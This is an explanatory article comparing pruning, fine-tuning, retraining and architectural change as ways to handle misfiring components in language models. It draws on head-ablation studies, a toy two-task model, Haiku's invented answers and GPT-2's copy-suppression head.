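# Pruning, retraining and architectural change as alternatives to fine-tuning for removing misfiring model components

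## What a misfiring component is, and four ways to deal with it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers can often pick out parts of a trained network that have recognisable functions. Here, a component means any separable part of this kind, whether an attention head, a neuron, a direction in a weight matrix or a whole layer. A component misfires when it acts on an input and makes the output worse. Developers who find a misfiring component can take the familiar approach of training the model further on new examples (fine-tuning), or they can cut the part out (pruning), train again from fresh weights (retraining) or redesign the network (architectural change).

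### A familiar name and an invented answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, sometimes invents an answer because a useful mechanism acts at the wrong moment. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happens inside the model when a user asks it a factual question. They trained a more readable stand-in for the network's neurons to obtain features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a single concept. One group of features, labelled "can't answer", is active by default for any question in the assistant format and leads to an apology. Other features, for known entities and known answers, suppress that group. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" group and the model answers basketball. The name Michael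 Batkin does not suppress the group, so the model declines to answer.

The researchers then asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the refusal returned. Probably the familiar name switched off the refusal although the model had no reliable answer, and the model gave a plausible title instead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, calls this a "misfire".

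Lindsey and colleagues warn that they had to push the features quite far from their ordinary values to get interesting effects, which suggests that they found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2 models. When they removed the "unknown entity" direction from the smaller model's weights, it refused much less often. But Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested two values of the same feature at a single point in the text. A value far outside the feature's natural range raised the rate of declined answers by 12 percentage points, while a value near the top of that range raised it by 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Experimenters can therefore change a model's behavior through a feature that the model itself makes little use of. This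 result concerns single features in a different model and doesn't refute the account of Haiku, but it is a good reason to treat the Karpathy case as a well-supported illustration and to leave open how many invented answers have this cause.

The case is instructive because the model also needs the misfiring features to answer the question about Jordan. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features on that question, the model sometimes output a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

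### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all these components belong to transformers, the standard design for large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Each layer has a set of attention heads and a block of neurons.

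Attention heads move information from one token to another. For the token at position i, a head computes a score for that token and for every earlier one, turns the scores into weights α that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of what each token has to offer:

head output at i = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, for all j up to i

where vⱼ is a vector that the head computes from token j. Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb must agree with "keys", four words back, and a head that puts most of its weight on "keys" can carry over the information that the subject is plural. A layer runs many heads side by side, each with weights of its own.

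The block of neurons is called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) or feedforward layer. It processes one token at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector and passes it through a simple function, which in the classic version turns negative sums into zero. If the result is above zero, the neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that result, to the block's output.

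Every token has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the vector for the token alone. Each head and neuron reads the current sum and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

It is practical to talk about removing a component because the network adds the components' outputs together. Switching off one head removes one term from the sum. Everything else still runs, although later layers receive a slightly different sum and may behave differently. Ablation means switching a component off temporarily to measure its effect. Within a layer, the network joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes them before they reach the running sum. To ablate one head, an experimenter has to zero its output before that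 multiplication. Zeroing a slice of the result removes part of every head's contribution, a mistake that *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes as a natural way to write the code.

### Net benefit

Whether a component does more harm than good depends on what one averages over. Let the loss be any number that measures how bad an output is. The net benefit of a component is then

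B = (expected loss without the component) − (expected loss with it)

with both averages over the same stated mix of inputs. If B is positive, the model does worse without the component. If B is negative, the model would be better off losing it.

The formula follows the measure of component importance in Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), with one change. They mostly measure loss against the full model's own outputs, which makes sense for explaining the model. But the full model then has the lowest possible loss, so no ablation could count as an improvement. Measuring harm requires a loss that compares outputs with correct answers, a variant they also mention.

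"Without the component" can also mean several things, because an experimenter can replace the component's output with zero, with its average, or with its value on another randomly chosen input. Li and Janson point out that any replacement can do harm by deleting information that the component carried, and that it may also insert misleading information, such as a value that later layers never received in training. Misleading information of this kind makes the component look more valuable than it is, so they search for the constant that does the least damage. The right replacement depends on the purpose. A developer who plans to set a head to zero permanently should measure B with zeros, side effects included, because that is the model users will get.

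Now a worked example, loosely modelled on Haiku. Suppose that a component lets the model answer questions, and that without it the model replies "I don't know" to everything. On 95% of questions the component helps, because the answer is right. On the other 5% it misfires and the answer is an invention. To put numbers on this, borrow a scoring rule from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs a penalty k. Counting lost points as loss,

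B = 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × k

The net benefit is 0.90 with a penalty of 1, 0.50 with a penalty of 9, zero with a penalty of 19, and −4 with a penalty of 99. The component and the questions are the same in all four cases.

The mix of questions can also change the sign of B. If the component misfires on a share p of the questions, then B = (1 − p) − kp, which is positive when p is below 1/(1 + k) and negative when p is above it.

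| Share of inputs with a misfire | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 | Penalty 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −4.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −9.00 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 | −19.00 |

Two developers can both measure a component's misfires correctly and still disagree about whether to keep it. In the column for a penalty of 9, a developer who tests the model on general-knowledge questions finds 5% misfires and concludes that the component is worth keeping. Another developer, who deploys the same model among people asking about obscure researchers, finds 20% misfires and concludes that it is worth removing.

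Kalai and colleagues tie the penalty to a confidence threshold t by setting k = t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability q then gains on average from answering only if q is above t. A penalty of 9 corresponds to t = 0.9, so the model must be right more than nine times in ten to gain from answering. The table applies the same rule to a whole mix of questions. Most popular benchmarks grade as in the column without a penalty, where an invented answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Under such grading, B stays positive until the component misfires on every input, so anyone who looks only at benchmark scores would see no reason to change it.

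The sign of B shows only whether leaving the component alone scores better than removing it. At 5% misfires and a penalty of 9, leaving it alone earns 0.50 points a question and removing it earns nothing, but a repair that stopped the component on exactly the bad 5% would earn 0.95. A positive B is therefore an argument against pruning but not against the other remedies.

### How successful training leaves a harmful component

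If training found the weights with the lowest possible average loss on the training data, no head would have a negative B, as long as B is measured by zeroing the head, on the training mix and with the training loss. Zeroing a head gives the same outputs as setting that head's share of the output matrix to zero, which is just another choice of weights for the same network, so it cannot lower the loss further. Real training doesn't reach this minimum, so a few components may be slightly harmful even by this measure, but larger harms need another explanation.

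The simplest explanation for a misfire is that the inputs, or the consequences of an error, changed after training. Language models first learn to predict the next token of ordinary text, where guessing is the right policy. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the assistant format, it continued with "pickleball". In ordinary text, the name of a sport does usually follow those words. The same guessing is a fault in an assistant whose users take its answers as fact.

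Tasks can also conflict within a single training run. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, prove for a small attention model that training can reach the best joint result on two tasks and still leave a head whose removal helps one and harms the other. A network can also carry out a function it needs in a place where doing so spoils an output that someone wants to use. Deleting that part then removes the function too, unless the network has somewhere else to carry it out.

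### What each remedy changes

Pruning removes a component permanently and leaves all other weights as they are. For a head or a neuron this means fixing its output at zero. For a direction it takes a small calculation. If d is the direction, written as a row of numbers with length one, and W is a matrix whose rows get added to the running sum, then

W_new = W − W dᵀ d

subtracts from each row the part that points along d. Applied to every matrix that writes to the running sum, this stops all parts of the network from writing in that direction, and it is how Ferrando and colleagues removed theirs. Pruning needs no training. It does need examples with known answers, some for choosing the component and others, held back, for checking the choice. Nguyen and colleagues chose heads with between 374 and 2,000 examples per task and ran each job on a single graphics processor. The weakness of pruning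 is that it applies to every input alike. It cannot keep the good 95%.

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a comparatively small set of new data. The developer may adjust all the weights or only a chosen few. The data must show the wanted behaviour, for instance questions about obscure people paired with an admission of ignorance, and usually also include enough ordinary questions to stop the model from refusing everything. Fine-tuning takes more computation per example than ablation because it repeatedly calculates how each adjustable weight affects the loss, but it can teach the model when a component should act. It is harder to say exactly what changes inside the model. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in Gemma 2 before its chat fine-tuning, and the same features affected refusals afterwards. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning repurposed an existing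 mechanism. If so, a fine-tuned model may still contain the old component, with different triggers.

Retraining starts again from newly initialized weights, for the whole network or part of it. Developers usually change the data as well, since the same data would tend to teach the same fault. The compute required depends on how much of the network is retrained. Training a new final layer on an otherwise frozen model can take little compute, whereas retraining a whole language model requires the full training data and the full computation again. Retraining may prevent the harmful component from forming, but this is not guaranteed, and it may introduce new faults where the old model worked correctly.

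Architectural change alters the computations a network can perform. A developer might add a gate that can turn down a head's output on some inputs, or an extra token that provides spare room to store information. New parts generally start without useful weights, so the change usually involves training, often from scratch. This approach suits cases where the network depends on the misfiring component's function and has no better place to perform it. Removing the component would then do damage, and retraining the same architecture might well recreate it.

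A developer who saved the old weights can undo any of these changes by returning to the old model. It is harder to withdraw the change and keep everything that came after it. The developer can restore a pruned head, and it will work as before if nobody has trained the rest of the network in the meantime. After fine-tuning, the developer can subtract the difference between the new and old weights, but that difference combines the wanted and unwanted effects, and there is no simple way to remove only one of them. The developer can leave a gate permanently open, but the surrounding weights were trained with the gate operating and may depend on it. A full retraining can't be withdrawn in this way because the new network has its own components, and the head that caused the trouble in the old one may have no counterpart.

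## Attention heads whose removal raises accuracy on one task

The most direct way to look for harmful heads is to switch off each one in turn and see whether the model's score rises. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this with an English-to-French translation model. Its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has 96 heads in six layers. The intact model scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly at the 1% level, and four of those raised it, by a small 0.15 to 0.24 points. With 96 heads tested at that threshold, about one removal should pass by chance.

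Michel and colleagues were mostly interested in the heads that made no difference, because removing those makes a model smaller and faster. To rank heads for pruning they used the score

I_h = average over inputs of |∂L/∂ξ_h|

where L is the loss and ξ_h is a multiplier on the output of head h, equal to 1 in the intact model. The score is high if a small change to the head would change the loss a lot, in either direction. Because of the absolute value, inputs where the head helps can't cancel inputs where it harms. In the net benefit they do cancel. A head that helps on half the inputs and does as much harm on the other half therefore has a net benefit near zero and a high I_h, and a developer who prunes by this score will keep it. Working up from the lowest scores, the researchers could prune about 20% of the heads in the translation model, and 40% of those in Google's older language model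 BERT, without a noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

They also warned that their single-head results came from specific and rather small test sets. When they repeated the measurements on a different kind of text, the effects of removing each head correlated with the original effects at above 0.5. The heads with the largest effects tended to be the same, but with a correlation of that size, a gain of 0.2 BLEU on one test set could easily disappear on another.

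Later researchers looked for harmful heads where they already suspected a conflict. A multilingual model of fixed size gets worse at each language as it learns more of them, and Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, attributed part of this interference to particular heads. They scored each head by its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of its average contribution across many combinations of the other heads. Pruning the heads with harmful scores improved performance on a chosen target language by up to 24.7%. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied questions where a model's stored knowledge contradicts the text it is given. Some heads in the later layers bring in the stored answer and others bring in the answer from the text, and pruning one group makes the model favour the other source. The researchers cautioned that these heads may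 also have other functions, such as tracking long-range connections in the input, which pruning would remove too.

### A search without a suspected conflict

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues dropped the requirement of a known conflict and asked whether, for an arbitrary task, a model has a few heads it would do better without. They tested three models with about three billion weights each: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, which have 576 each.

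The researchers first set each head's output to zero, one head at a time, measured accuracy on a discovery set of examples, and kept the ten heads whose removal raised accuracy most. Then they tested every pair and triple of those ten (45 + 120 = 165 further tests) and picked the best set of one, two or three heads. If two sets gained equally, they chose the one that caused fewer errors on examples the intact model had answered correctly. For SmolLM3, which has 576 heads, this takes 741 tests per task, whereas testing every triple would take almost 32 million.

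Only after fixing the choice did they measure it on separate, held-out examples. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task:

| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 70.40% → 83.50% | 89.50% → 90.90% | 68.00% → 74.30% | 1,000 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 50.40% → 52.00% | 60.40% → 62.20% | 47.80% → 53.00% | 500 |
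| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 82.57% → 84.92% | 80.21% → 82.35% | 78.72% → 81.25% | 3,270 |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 75.75% → 77.05% | 75.02% → 76.66% | 71.64% → 73.78% | 10,042 |

Zeroing at most three of SmolLM3's 576 heads, without any training, raised its arithmetic accuracy by 13.1 percentage points. SmolLM3 can write out its reasoning before answering, but the researchers switched that mode off. Llama gained 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on programming. The other nine gains were between 1.29 and 2.54 points.

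Some of these small gains are much less likely than others to be due to chance. On the Python task, SmolLM3's 1.6 points amount to eight programs out of 500. If the removal changed the outcome on a few dozen programs, some for better and some for worse, a net gain of eight could easily be luck. The same model's gain on HellaSwag is smaller in percentage points but amounts to about 130 questions. Even if the removal changed a thousand answers, chance would rarely produce a net gain that large.

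The authors caution that twelve successes don't establish that every model has such heads for every task. They also don't know how much the chosen heads and the gains would vary with a different discovery set. Their search can miss combinations of heads that help only when removed together, because each head has to look promising on its own to reach the second stage. A failed search would therefore not prove that a model has no such heads.

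The gains were also measured only on the task for which the search chose the heads, so they don't show how removing the arithmetic heads affects everything else SmolLM3 does. This gap may matter more to a developer than the previous one. In earlier work with other colleagues, Bair and Kolter found small sets of heads whose removal badly damages one task and largely spares unrelated ones (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*). If some heads matter that much for a single task, a removal that seems harmless on arithmetic might badly damage a task that nobody measured.

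### Two tasks that disagree about one feature

Why would successful training leave such heads in place? Nguyen and colleagues answer with a model small enough to analyse completely. It receives three numbers and has to predict one. Let U, V and W be independent coin flips, each equal to +1 or −1. The model trains on an equal mix of two tasks:

Task A: the input is (U, V, 0) and the right output is bV.

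Task B: the input is (U, 0, W) and the right output is aU + cW.

Here a, b and c are fixed positive numbers. U is irrelevant in task A but useful in task B. The model has three attention heads, but its prediction reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs, w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each coefficient is the sum of the three heads' contributions to it. The model must use the same w₀ for both tasks.

On task A the model's error is w₀U + (w₁ − b)V. The risk is the average of the squared error. Since U and V are independent and average to zero, the cross term vanishes, and since U² = V² = 1, what remains is

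risk on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

and in the same way

risk on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)².

The best values of w₁ and w₂ are b and c. For w₀, training on the equal mix must minimise w₀² + (w₀ − a)². The derivative, 4w₀ − 2a, is zero at w₀ = t, where t = a/2. The trained model therefore uses U at half the strength that task B needs, and its risk is t² on each task.

The three heads could share w₀ in any proportion, but the main theorem shows that ordinary gradient descent, starting from very small random weights, puts practically all of each coefficient into a single head. A head's contribution to a coefficient is o·v·tanh(q·k), where q, k, v and o are four of its weights. Early in training, each of these weights grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three, so growth is extremely slow when all are tiny and speeds up as they increase. One head's weights become large before the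 others' do. As that head fits the coefficient, it reduces the error that drives growth, so the other two heads stay close to where they started.

A random head carries each of U, V and W, and the three draws are independent, so the head that carries U carries neither V nor W with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In that case, deleting the head sets w₀ to 0 and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, apart from tiny remainders. The risk on task A drops from t² to 0, and the risk on task B rises from (t − a)² = t² to a² = 4t².

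Deleting the head raises the average risk over both tasks from t² to 2t², so the model gets worse at what it was trained to do, but the deletion still benefits anyone who cares only about task A. In other draws, the head may carry U and W. Deleting it then still brings task A's risk to zero, since W never occurs in that task, but task B's risk rises more. If the head carries U and V, task A's risk becomes b², so the deletion helps on that task only if b is smaller than t.

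The proof assumes a fixed encoding of the inputs, weight matrices that keep the three features separate, very small starting weights and noiseless data. Real language models meet none of these conditions, and the authors say they haven't identified the mechanism behind the gains in their experiments.

### The four remedies in the toy model

Nguyen and colleagues consider only deletion. The following calculation, which is not one of their results, extends their toy model to estimate how all four remedies would perform if the mix of tasks changed after training.

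Take a = 2, so that t = 1. The developer trained the model on equal shares of the two tasks, but a share p of the inputs that users send comes from task A. The coefficients for V and W are already right, so only w₀ matters:

average risk = p·w₀² + (1 − p)(w₀ − 2)²

If the developer does not change the model, w₀ is 1. The average risk is then p + (1 − p) = 1 for every mix.

Pruning the head sets w₀ to 0, and the average risk becomes 4(1 − p). This is below 1, the average risk with the head in place, only if p is above 3/4. The threshold is this high because pruning lowers the risk by 1 on every input from task A but raises it by 3 on every input from task B.

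Fine-tuning or retraining on the new mix can move w₀ to its best value. The slope of the average risk is 2p·w₀ + 2(1 − p)(w₀ − 2), which simplifies to 2w₀ − 4(1 − p). It is zero at w₀ = 2(1 − p). Putting this value back gives

p·4(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·4p² = 4p(1 − p)

With p = 0.8, the best w₀ is 0.4. The risk is 0.16 on task A and 2.56 on task B, and the average is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 2.56 = 0.64.

An architectural change can remove the compromise. The input's third number is 0 in task A and ±1 in task B, so a gate that multiplies the head's output by the square of that number would silence the head on task A and leave it unchanged on task B. Training can then raise the head's coefficient to the full 2, and the risk is zero on both tasks.

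| Share of inputs from task A | Left alone | Head pruned | Fine-tuned or retrained | Gate added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Further training never does worse than pruning in this table, since it could also settle on w₀ = 0. But its advantage is only 4(1 − p)², which shrinks quickly as task B becomes rare. At 90% the two perform almost equally well, and a developer might reasonably choose pruning because it needs no training.

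The toy model also favors fine-tuning. It assumes unlimited, noise-free data, no other abilities that further training could damage, and a developer who knows p. If the developer tunes the model for a share of 80% but the true share is 50%, then with w₀ = 0.4 the average risk is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 2.56 = 1.36. This is worse than doing nothing but better than the 2.00 from pruning.

Keeping the head and training only a multiplier on its output is a compromise between pruning and ordinary fine-tuning that takes little compute. In the toy model, with p = 0.8, a multiplier of 0.4 does exactly as well as retraining, because the head carries nothing except U. *Focusing on Language* (2025) tests this kind of training on three multilingual language models. The researchers picked the 2% of heads that mattered most for a given language, gave each a trainable multiplier and left all other weights alone.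 They trained 14 to 20 numbers per model on 200 examples, which took about 30 seconds. Accuracy on questions about a passage rose by 5 percentage points on average. Multipliers on randomly chosen heads raised it by about one point, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right heads.

### The same trade-off in language models

Work on distracting text suggests where the break-even point might lie in practice. Language models tend to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. After the sentence "Paris is part of France", a model asked which country Tokyo is in becomes more likely to answer France. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, traced much of this effect to between 2% and 4% of the attention heads. To find these heads, they attached a trainable on-off switch to every head, with a penalty for each head switched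 off, and selected the heads that this method identified for at least half of 16 kinds of fact.

Switching those heads off reduced the preceding sentence's influence on the models, and Liu and Chu report that it did not hurt performance. But the preceding sentence never contained the right answer in these tests, so they measured the benefit almost entirely on the equivalent of the toy model's task A.

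Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, tested four models on multiple-choice medical questions with an added sentence that brought one wrong option to mind without changing the right answer. In one case the patient's aunt mentions a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and the model picks "teardrop cells" as its answer. The researchers switched off heads that earlier work had linked to distraction, using development data to choose them separately for each model. Average accuracy rose from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the added sentence pointed to the correct option, the same removal cut accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. The models now avoided the option the sentence suggested rather than ignoring the sentence.

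These four percentages give a break-even point. If a share p of the added sentences mislead, removing the heads gains 18.0 points on that share and loses 45.6 points on the rest. Removal raises overall accuracy only if 18.0p is greater than 45.6(1 − p), that is, if p is above about 0.72. This is close to the toy model's 3/4 by coincidence, but both thresholds are high because removal loses more where the heads help than it gains where they harm.

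The researchers got much better results by stopping all later words from attending to the added sentence, in every head and layer. Accuracy was then 64.4% with a misleading sentence and 65.0% with a helpful one. This requires knowing which sentence to block, so they built a procedure that decides for each question. It first blocks each sentence in turn to find the one that most supports the model's current answer. It then compares the model's internal representation of that sentence with that of the rest of the case, and blocks the sentence only if the two match unusually badly. The second check is needed because the most influential sentence in an ordinary question often describes a key symptom.

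On three models, the procedure raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 points on questions with a distracting sentence and lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1 points on the same questions without that sentence. It does the job of the gate in the toy model, though imperfectly, and leaves the weights unchanged. It is slow because the model has to run again for every sentence. Qwen3-8B, one of the three models, took 819 milliseconds per question with the procedure, up from 41 without it.

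### How many heads a model can lose

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tested whether removing larger numbers of heads also helps. They used StarCoder2, a family of models that write computer code, to fill in missing pieces of Java programs, such as a text string or the end of a line. They grouped each head's attention patterns into types and trained a classifier to predict, from these types alone, whether the model's completion would be right. They then ranked the heads by their influence on the classifier's prediction and zeroed increasing numbers of them, from one to 800.

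The test for each setting used 1,000 completions that the model had originally got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. Zeroing a few heads from either end of the ranking raised accuracy. The best result came from the largest model when predicting line endings, where zeroing heads corrected 271 more answers than it spoiled. For text strings, the best net gain was 112, in the smallest model. The ranking seems to identify influential heads rather than specifically harmful ones, since removing heads associated with right answers helped as well as removing those associated with wrong answers.

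The study's headline gain of 13.6% comes from the surplus of 271 in 2,000, but half of that sample consisted of the model's mistakes. The gain may not carry over to a task the model usually gets right, where there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that the removal corrected 321 of the 1,000 wrong completions and spoiled 50 of the 1,000 right ones. On a task where the model is right 90% of the time, the same rates would correct 32.1% of the wrong answers and spoil 5% of the right ones, lowering accuracy by about 1.3 points.

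Removing more heads made accuracy collapse suddenly. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, text-string completion broke down once the researchers had zeroed 100 heads from the end of the ranking associated with wrong answers, or 200 from the opposite end. Line-ending completion broke down at 200 and 400 heads, respectively. The middle-sized model, with 1,152 heads, collapsed at about 200 heads for text strings and 400 for line endings. Past these points, every completion was wrong. When the researchers zeroed random heads, or heads with little influence on the classifier, performance declined gradually.

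Katzy and colleagues suspect that a model contains several competing circuits that can complete the same piece of code. Removing a few heads would let one circuit win, and the collapse would come when the last circuit breaks. They say this idea needs more research. It fits the results, but so would a simpler account in which some of the removed heads merely disturb the output and the later layers can compensate for only a limited amount of damage.

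Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed heads one at a time from four language models and tested each altered model on 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Removing either of two heads in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B reduced its accuracy on algebra from 94% to 2%. Most other removals made little difference, and some helped. The most striking gain was in a smaller model specialised in mathematics, whose accuracy on counting and probability rose from 63% to 79% when one head was removed. Judging by the steps between the reported scores, that category has only about 38 problems, so the gain is about six more correct answers, and it is the best result among 48 heads.

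### Pruned variants as a source of different answers

A common way to get better answers is to have a model attempt a problem several times and keep the best attempt. This works only if the attempts differ in substance, but one model's attempts often differ mainly in wording. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen remove a different head for each attempt, which gives a set of slightly different models that may fail on different problems. This can help even if no removal improves the model on average. The models take up hardly any extra memory because they share the same weights.

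The researchers still had to choose which heads to remove for a given problem. They represented each problem and each head as a point in the same space. Using 1,500 training problems from each of two collections, they moved each problem's point closer to the heads whose removal had led to a correct answer. They also moved apart the points for heads whose removal solved the same problems, to make the selection more varied. For a new problem, the method takes the N nearest heads, removes them one at a time and produces one answer with each altered model.

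The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of the N answers was right. By this measure, the method beat ordinary repeated sampling for nearly all values of N, on both competition problems and school arithmetic. It also beat a random choice among heads that had done well in training, and its lead was largest with one to four attempts. The measure assumes that the right answer can always be recognised when it appears. In practice, a developer would need some other way to choose an answer, such as a majority vote or a second model that scores the answers, and would lose some of the gain whenever that method chose a wrong one.

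## An attention head that looks harmful on a narrow test

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, and at least two of them seem harmful when the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to". The right answer is Anna, the name that occurs only once. Researchers measure the model's margin, which is the final score (or logit) of the right name minus that of the repeated name. Three heads called name movers raise Anna's score by copying the name from earlier in the sentence, and two called negative heads lower it. The stronger negative head is L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero). A developer looking for heads to prune because they reduce the margin on this test would probably choose L10H7.

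### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that L10H7 does much the same thing on all kinds of text, and that it usually helps. For example, when the model reads "All's fair in love and", earlier layers raise the score of "love", since a word that has just occurred often occurs again. L10H7 computes its attention from the running sum at "and", which now favours "love", so it attends strongly to the earlier "love". It then adds a vector to the running sum that lowers the score of "love", and "war" becomes the top prediction. Without the head, the model completes the phrase as "love and love", according to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing on the same work.

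The same steps explain the names test, except that here the copied word is right. The name movers make "Anna" a more likely prediction, and because "Anna" occurs earlier in the sentence, L10H7 makes it less likely.

McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, to test whether this account holds beyond a few examples. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head helped most, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, a word from earlier in the text was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head lowers the score of another "Adobe", which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

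They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and from each of these they kept only the part of the output that lowers the token's own score. If D is the average distance between the output probabilities of the intact model and those of an altered one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), then

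share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression left) / D(head replaced by its average output)

The procedure preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect. It also preserves more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though none scores as high. A stricter version, which computed L10H7's attention only from the predicted words, preserved 25%, or 61% after the researchers allowed for related words and fitted corrections for each token. Copy suppression is clearly L10H7's main role, but nobody has worked out exactly what triggers it.

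### When lowering a score pays

A short calculation, which is not from the study, shows why a head like this can be useful on ordinary text and harmful on the names test. Suppose that the model gives a copied word probability p, that the word is actually next a share q of the time, and that the head takes s off its score. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right word. On average it changes by

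q·s + ln(1 − p + p·e^(−s))

For small s, the change in loss is about (q − p)·s, so suppression lowers the loss when the model is overconfident about copied words (p > q). With p = 0.6, q = 0.4 and s = 1, the loss falls by 0.077. On the names test the copied word is always right, so q is 1, and the same suppression raises the loss by 0.523. A larger set of similar sentences would produce the same misleading result, because copying is right in all of them.

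McDougall and colleagues found that head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small spreads the model's probability over more words and reduces overconfidence, whereas most heads do the opposite. They also write that removing the head's direct effect would make the model underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with that measurement. On OpenWebText, the head lowers the average loss, which is about 3, by roughly 0.01, but it worsens almost as many predictions as it improves.

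Almost all heads in the last three layers do harm on more than a quarter of predictions, and two of the model's heads do harm on more than half, although their average effect is beneficial. The number of misfires is therefore a poor reason to prune a head. Pruning L10H7 would have widened the margin on a test that the model already passes, since the negative heads don't change its top answer there. It would also have made the model's predictions worse on ordinary text.

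Suppression can even help on the names test. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied three models from Pythia, a family of open models. The suppressing heads in these models lower the score of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Replacing one such head with its average output cut the margin by 2.66 in the model with 160 million weights, 1.76 in the 410-million model and 1.59 in the one-billion model.

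These heads take time to form. After 2,000 training steps, the smallest model chose the right name only 32% of the time because it already copied repeated names but hardly suppressed them. Replacing a selected set of copying heads with their average outputs improved the margin by 0.80 then, so an early check would have marked them for pruning. Further training fixed the problem without removing the copying heads. When the researchers put only the suppressing head's final weights into the early model, accuracy rose to 69%.

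This order of events supports the idea that suppression develops to correct indiscriminate copying, one of several explanations that McDougall and colleagues consider. But that idea can't fully explain suppression. In the tiny models studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head runs in parallel with the copying head, so it has no access to the copying head's output, yet it still lowers the loss slightly.

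### Self-repair

A representative mix of text does not solve every problem with measuring net benefit. Later components also respond when an experimenter switches a head off, and they often make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair by comparing the change in the final score with the head's direct effect, which is what the head's own output adds to the score of the right next token:

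self-repair = (change in final score) − (change in direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, in models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama-7B. On the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. They found no rule for the amount of self-repair, which varied between heads and, for the same head, between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head that supported the right answer raised that answer's score.

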